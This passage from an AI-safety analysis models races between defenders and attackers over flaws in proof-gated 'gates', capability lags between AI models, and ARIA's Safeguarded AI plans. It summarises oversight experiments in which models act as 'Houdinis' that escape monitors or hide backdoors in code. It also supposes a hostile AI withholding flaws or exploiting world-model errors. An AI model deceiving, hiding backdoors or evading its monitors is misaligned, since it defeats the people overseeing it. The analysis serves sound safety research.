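| Finding and closing enforcement gaps | A small one for big, old systems, a much larger one for a small gate that defenders search before anyone uses it | The number of flaws, the head start and the time owners take to install repairs |

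Attackers need only one way through, so the regime can tolerate no larger a capability gap than its least tolerant job can. A biosafety board could safely check proofs from an AI far more capable than its own and still lose to the more capable AI because of one missing rule.

Nobody has a good way to measure how well people and weaker AI write specifications when facing a stronger opponent. The search for flaws is easier to measure.

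### A race to find flaws

Suppose the gate on a DNA synthesiser has a flaw that neither side knows about. Defenders find it at a rate of d per month, so the chance that they still haven't found it after t months is e^(−dt). Attackers find it at a rate of a per month, but start searching T months later.

For the attackers to find the flaw first, the defenders have to miss it during the whole head start, which has probability e^(−dT). Then both sides are searching, and the attackers' chance of getting there first is their share of the total search rate, a/(a + d). Multiplying the two gives

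P(attackers find it first) = e^(−dT) · a/(a + d).

Suppose the defenders would find a flaw at an average rate of once per month (d = 1), the attackers at four times that rate (a = 4), and the defenders have a three-month head start (T = 3). The defenders have about a 5% chance of missing the flaw during the head start. If they miss it, the attackers have an 80% chance of finding it first. Overall, the attackers therefore find it first about 4% of the time.

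A gate may have many flaws, and defenders who search at a quarter of the attackers' speed have to win on all of them, so their position is less comfortable than it sounds. The first row of this table gives their chances if the flaws are independent, and each of the other rows changes one number.

| Attackers' speed and defenders' head start | 1 flaw | 10 flaws | 100 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times the defenders' speed, 3 months | 96% | 67% | 2% |
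| 40 times the defenders' speed, 3 months | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 4 times the defenders' speed, 6 months | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |

Making the attackers ten times faster barely changes the results, whether there is one flaw or ten. Even infinitely fast attackers can't find a flaw that the defenders closed before the attackers started, so their chance of finding each flaw never exceeds e^(−dT), which is 5% here. Doubling the head start helps the defenders far more than the extra speed helps the attackers.

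The formula also gives the head start defenders need. To have a 95% chance of finding every flaw first, with d = 1 and a = 4, they need 2.8 months for one flaw, 5.1 for ten and 7.4 for 100. Each tenfold increase in the number of flaws adds another 2.3 months. If attackers were infinitely fast, defenders would need only about a week more.

The defenders' own speed matters a great deal, though. If they find flaws at a rate of 0.25 a month and the attackers at a rate of 1, the attackers are still four times as fast, but the attackers' chance of finding each flaw first rises from 4% to 38%. With ten flaws, the defenders' chance of finding all of them first falls to about 1%. So a weak trusted AI is dangerous mainly because it gets through too little of the search during the head start, and less because of how much faster its opponent is.

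Proofs help by reducing the number of flaws. If a gate has 100 flaws and a proof rules out a class that includes 90 of them, the defenders' chance in the first row rises from 2% to 67%, even though they search no faster.

### Where the race is too simple

A flaw stays open until it is patched, so if the repair takes r months to reach every machine, the defenders' useful head start is only T − r. Project Glasswing gave them about two months, and organisations outside health care typically take two to three months to install a patch. If installation takes two months, the useful head start is zero, and attackers who are four times as fast win on 80% of flaws. If it takes three months, the attackers effectively have a one-month head start. The defenders then win only if the attackers search for that month without success, which has probability e^(−4), and then lose the race that follows, so the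 defenders win on about 0.4% of flaws.

In that situation the ratio matters a great deal. If the attackers were only as fast as the defenders, the defenders' chance would be 18%, about 50 times higher. The attackers' speed matters little only while the defenders still have a head start after repairs.

The formula also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose the defenders find half the flaws at a rate of 2 a month and can't find the other half. Their average rate is still 1, but the attackers get about 50% of the flaws instead of 4%, and a longer head start wouldn't help. Weaker AI may well have blind spots like this. In Anthropic's test on logic bugs, the newest model found unfamiliar bugs that a model about a year older had missed. The older model might have found some of them with more attempts, but defenders can't count on that.

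Treating flaws as independent is too pessimistic in one respect. If a programmer made the same mistake in 100 places, defenders who find it once will look for the other 99, so their chance of closing all 100 is closer to 96% than to 2%. But if they don't recognise the pattern, they miss all 100.

The rates at which each side finds flaws also change. Both sides get better models every few months, and each new generation starts another race over the flaws that earlier ones missed. Updates can add new flaws, and attackers who are already searching will find 80% of those first unless the defenders search each update before releasing it. The simple race describes a gate with a few thousand lines of rarely changed code much better than it describes an operating system.

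### Turning months into ratios

People usually give the gap between two AI systems in months, but analysing the race requires a ratio. A rough conversion uses the *time horizon*, a metric from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons double about every 3.6 months, according to the current estimate in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A lag of L months then corresponds to a ratio of 2^(L/3.6), which is about 3 for six months, 10 for a year and 100 for two years.

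These ratios are less uncertain than the time horizons they are calculated from. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would put the ratio for a year's lag between about 8 and 13. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount cancels out of the ratio.

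The choice of tasks makes more difference. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. At that rate, a one-year lag would mean a ratio of 17.

AI may also improve more slowly on real work than on benchmark tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI completes much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete in practice with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If that is right, a year's lag may mean less than a tenfold gap on messy work such as writing a hospital's safety rules.

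None of these figures measures how fast a model finds flaws, but Anthropic's logic-bug test allows a crude estimate. The older model found 5 of the 21 bugs and the newer one found 15. If each model found every bug at the same constant rate and had the same amount of time, the newer one was about 4.6 times as fast (−ln(6/21) / −ln(16/21)). On the nine unfamiliar bugs, of which the older model found one and the newer one five, the same calculation gives about 7. So a year's lag might mean a five- to sevenfold difference in how fast models find logic bugs, somewhat less than the tenfold difference in task length. With so few bugs, the true ratio could easily be 3 or 15.

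### How far behind open models are

Most attackers can't get unrestricted access to the best closed models, but they can download open ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the open models' current scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

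Open models are further behind in hacking. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and breaking codes. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it used few scenarios. Barry reaches a similar figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* for GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

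In task length, a lag of four to seven months is a ratio of about 2 to 4.

The fall in defenders' head start since 2025 matters more than the ratio suggests. If defenders find flaws at a rate of 1 a month, losing two months of head start makes attackers about 7 times as likely to find any given flaw first, and losing three months makes them 20 times as likely.

### What this means for the three attackers

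When the attackers are people using open models, defenders with the best closed models get each level of hacking ability four to seven months earlier. If repairs take two to three months to install, one to five months of that lead remain. Suppose both sides find flaws at a rate of one a month once they have the ability. With one month left, the attackers have an 18% chance of finding each flaw before its repair is installed, so the defenders have only a 13% chance of repairing all of ten flaws in time. With five months left, they have a 97% chance. Today's lag could therefore be more than enough or far too short, depending largely on how quickly owners install repairs. A hospital that takes 491 days to install them, the average for health care organisations, can lose to attackers whose AI is more than a year out of date.

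This case favours the defenders because it assumes that they can use the best models freely. If a biosafety board will trust only an open model on its own computers, the board is the side with the weaker model. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, describes an analysis by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, which put the general gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model of any size was three points below the top closed model, but the best one that fits on one server was 10 points below. The best open models are very large. Kimi K3, for example, needs about 1.56 terabytes of memory for its weights alone, and Mozilla's configuration for it lists at least 64 AI chips.

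Defenders get no head start from their AI against attackers whose AI is as strong as their best, such as a rival state or a thief with a copy of their model. If both sides begin searching together, the defenders have an even chance of finding each flaw first, and about one chance in a thousand of finding all of ten flaws first. They can still create a head start for a new gate by searching it before they sell it, because attackers can't study a design they haven't seen. If each flaw takes either side a month to find on average, and the defenders search for six months before the attackers start, they have an 88% chance of finding all of 100 flaws first. That advantage disappears if the attackers steal the design along with the model. Owners of existing systems can't get this head start, since anyone can already search the software they use.

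One kind of capability gap is between the newest AI, which is stronger but which nobody trusts, and the AI that defenders are willing to rely on, which might be a year old. The newest AI may also not be public, since companies have internal models more powerful than those they release, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post about AI that improves itself. The post also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a company's time horizons doubled every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6, a trusted model six months old would have about a tenth of the newest model's time horizon.

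The race formula implies that defenders can tolerate even a tenfold gap if they start searching early enough, but it assumes that the trusted AI can eventually find every flaw. With d = 1, a = 10 and a head start of six months, the attacker finds each flaw first only 0.2% of the time. If each flaw instead has a 5% chance of being invisible to the trusted AI, there is a 60% chance that none of ten flaws is invisible, and no head start can raise the defenders' chance of success above that. With two flaws, the limit is 90%.

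Asking the stronger system to reveal the flaws that defenders can't see doesn't remove this limit, because a hostile system may withhold one. Against this attacker, fewer flaws help more than extra time. A gate that does very little, with proofs covering most of it, could tolerate a capability gap that an ordinary operating system could not.

### How weaker AI does without proofs

A different way to study the gap is to have weaker AI systems try to catch stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with four games. Tegmark is a co-author. In each game a *Guard* tries to stop a *Houdini*, which tries to escape its oversight. The researchers ran many pairings of language models and gave each model ratings on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the Houdini's rating in a game is E_H and the Guard's is E_G, the Guard should win with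 probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it about 9%. A model's rating in a particular game can differ from its general rating, for which the researchers used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then fitted lines relating the two and estimated how well oversight would work if the overseen system was 400 points ahead in general ability:

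- In *Mafia*, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly against them. The overseers succeed 13.5% of the time.
- In *Debate*, a judge listens to two AIs defend opposite answers and picks one. The judge succeeds 51.7% of the time, but guessing would give 50%.
- In *Backdoor Code*, a reviewer reads a program and decides whether someone has hidden a malicious function in it. The reviewer succeeds 10.0% of the time.
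- In *Wargames*, a monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping, in a story told by a third model. The monitor succeeds 9.4% of the time.

Success generally fell further as the gap grew, except in Debate, where it levelled off near 50%.

These estimates already assume *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating in the game. If the Guard directly faces a Houdini 400 points ahead in general ability, it wins half the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. In some cases that Engels and colleagues calculated, extra steps raised the chance of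 success from about 5% to about 95%. When the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, a single step appears to work best, because every extra step is another chance to fail.

Defenders in a proof-gated regime don't have to win such games to check proofs. If they did, these results would be alarming. In Backdoor Code, the hidden function has to pass the program's ordinary tests but give a wrong answer on at least one input. The Guards had no specification or proof, so they had to judge the code by reading it. A proof that the program gives the right answer on *every* input would rule out such a function, whatever the Houdini's rating.

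Engels and colleagues expect a model's rating in a game to stay flat until it can play at all, then rise with general ability, and level off once it plays perfectly. They tested this with a game in which players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win by answering each of the opponent's moves with the number that makes the two add up to 5. Once a model knows this, a more intelligent opponent can't beat it from those positions. A sound proof checker is similarly at its ceiling, because it never accepts an invalid proof, however capable the attacker who wrote it.

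The other jobs look more like the four games. A reviewer of a specification written by a stronger AI has to notice what it leaves out, much as the Guards had to notice hidden code. The estimates are therefore a reason for pessimism about letting a much stronger system write specifications, though they are only a rough guide. Many details of Backdoor Code also made the Guards' work easier than real reviewing. Its backdoors only had to get past automated tests, and people often found them obvious. Real attackers can also spread an attack over many files. Surprisingly, more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they were better at hiding the working ones. The models also deceived because the researchers told them to, and a system with its own reasons to deceive might do it better or worse.

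A regime would also have to succeed repeatedly, because developers keep releasing new models. Engels and colleagues suggest using a half-life to measure how long oversight lasts. If oversight has a 1% chance of failing permanently with each new generation, the chance that it still works falls to one half after about 69 generations. With a new generation every three months, that would take about 17 years. With a 10% chance of failure per generation, it would take less than two years.

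### Ammann's range

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for AI systems within a certain range of capability. At the lower end are systems that could significantly help people cause large-scale harm, for which today's tests and safety training are probably not enough. The range extends up to systems that could discover new physics by computation alone. For these systems, Ammann wants to contain the AI and still get useful answers from it, without trying to change its goals.

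The upper limit seems too generous, because an attacker doesn't need new physics if the world model omits some known physics. "Row Hammer" attacks use ordinary electrical effects, and the attack on SIKE used a theorem from 1997. A better limit would be the point at which a system can find important omissions in the world model before the defenders do. That point depends on the world model as well as the AI. People can list most of what matters in a lock or a small chip, so a stronger system would have few omissions to find, but it would have vastly more to find in a model of a living cell.

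Ammann partly deals with this by restricting the approach to domains that scientists understand well, and by limiting the period each proof has to cover. For example, defenders could approve a power grid's controller for one hour at a time. If they haven't verified it for the next hour before the current one ends, the grid shuts down or switches to a safe mode. A shorter period makes each proof easier but leaves less time to produce the next one. Between proofs, Ammann's approach relies on the simple backup controller to take over when necessary.

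Errors in the world model still accumulate when each proof covers only a short period. If the model has a one in ten thousand chance of being wrong at each step, a proof over ten steps holds with a probability of at least 99.9%. After a thousand such periods, or 10,000 steps, that lower bound falls to 37%. Operators can improve on this only if they measure the real grid at every restart and notice when it has departed from the model.

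The calculation also requires the one-in-10,000 figure to hold for the actions the AI chooses. If the world model is wrong about one action in 10,000, a controller choosing at random would seldom hit the error, but a hostile AI that knew about it could choose that action every time. A bigger capability gap therefore makes the same world model less reliable, even though the proof is unchanged.

The backup controller is much less sensitive to the capability gap because it only has to check whether the next few steps could put the grid in an unrecoverable state, which doesn't require understanding the AI's plan. It therefore seems the most promising part of Ammann's position for physical systems. It still needs a correct account of which states are recoverable, and a machine that can actually switch control away from the AI.

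Critics doubt that the range contains enough useful work. In the discussion of the piece, one commenter with a background in program synthesis asked what fraction of economically valuable tasks could be verified this way. Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build models that are both safe and precise enough to be useful, and asked for a demonstration. The AI-assisted verification of Signal and SymCrypt has since provided part of that demonstration, but only for software, whose behaviour can be described exactly. It didn't require predicting the behaviour of something like a power grid or a human body.

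Another commenter, who works on the approach, prefers to treat it as one imperfect layer of protection among several. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets through. This is a sensible way to use proofs against weak attackers, but a much stronger AI would look for a single plan that gets past all three layers, so their failures would no longer be independent.

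### Why ARIA changed its plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to test these ideas in practice, but its aims have since changed considerably. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help persuade the world to release powerful AI only behind a verified *gatekeeper*, a program that checks each of the AI's outputs before it takes effect.

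Rapid progress in frontier models then undercut ARIA's plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI. By late 2025, with applications about to close, Dalrymple had come to think ARIA would probably choose no team. According to ARIA's account that November, its chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The agency cancelled the competition. It also expanded the purpose of its formal tools beyond controlling physical systems to include verifying software and hardware and checking the work of groups of AI agents.

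In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives another reason besides the speed of AI progress, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had argued for starting there on the grounds that people learn much faster in information technology whether something works, and that AI might change society sooner than expected.

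The change supports the optimists about proofs, since ARIA expects to get its provers from frontier companies. It also supports the pessimists about coverage, since ARIA has stopped relying on governments to put powerful AI behind gates in time. A power grid's owner can install a verified firewall to protect the grid without waiting for governments to agree, but the firewall doesn't stop anyone from running a dangerous AI somewhere else.

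ARIA's plan still depends on people being able to steer the AI they use. Ammann wants small teams to direct and audit much larger groups of AI agents, using tools that point out hidden assumptions and surprising cases. Those tools will also use AI, and the plan leaves open whether frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". If they don't, people will have much less reason to trust the agents' help with the next specification.
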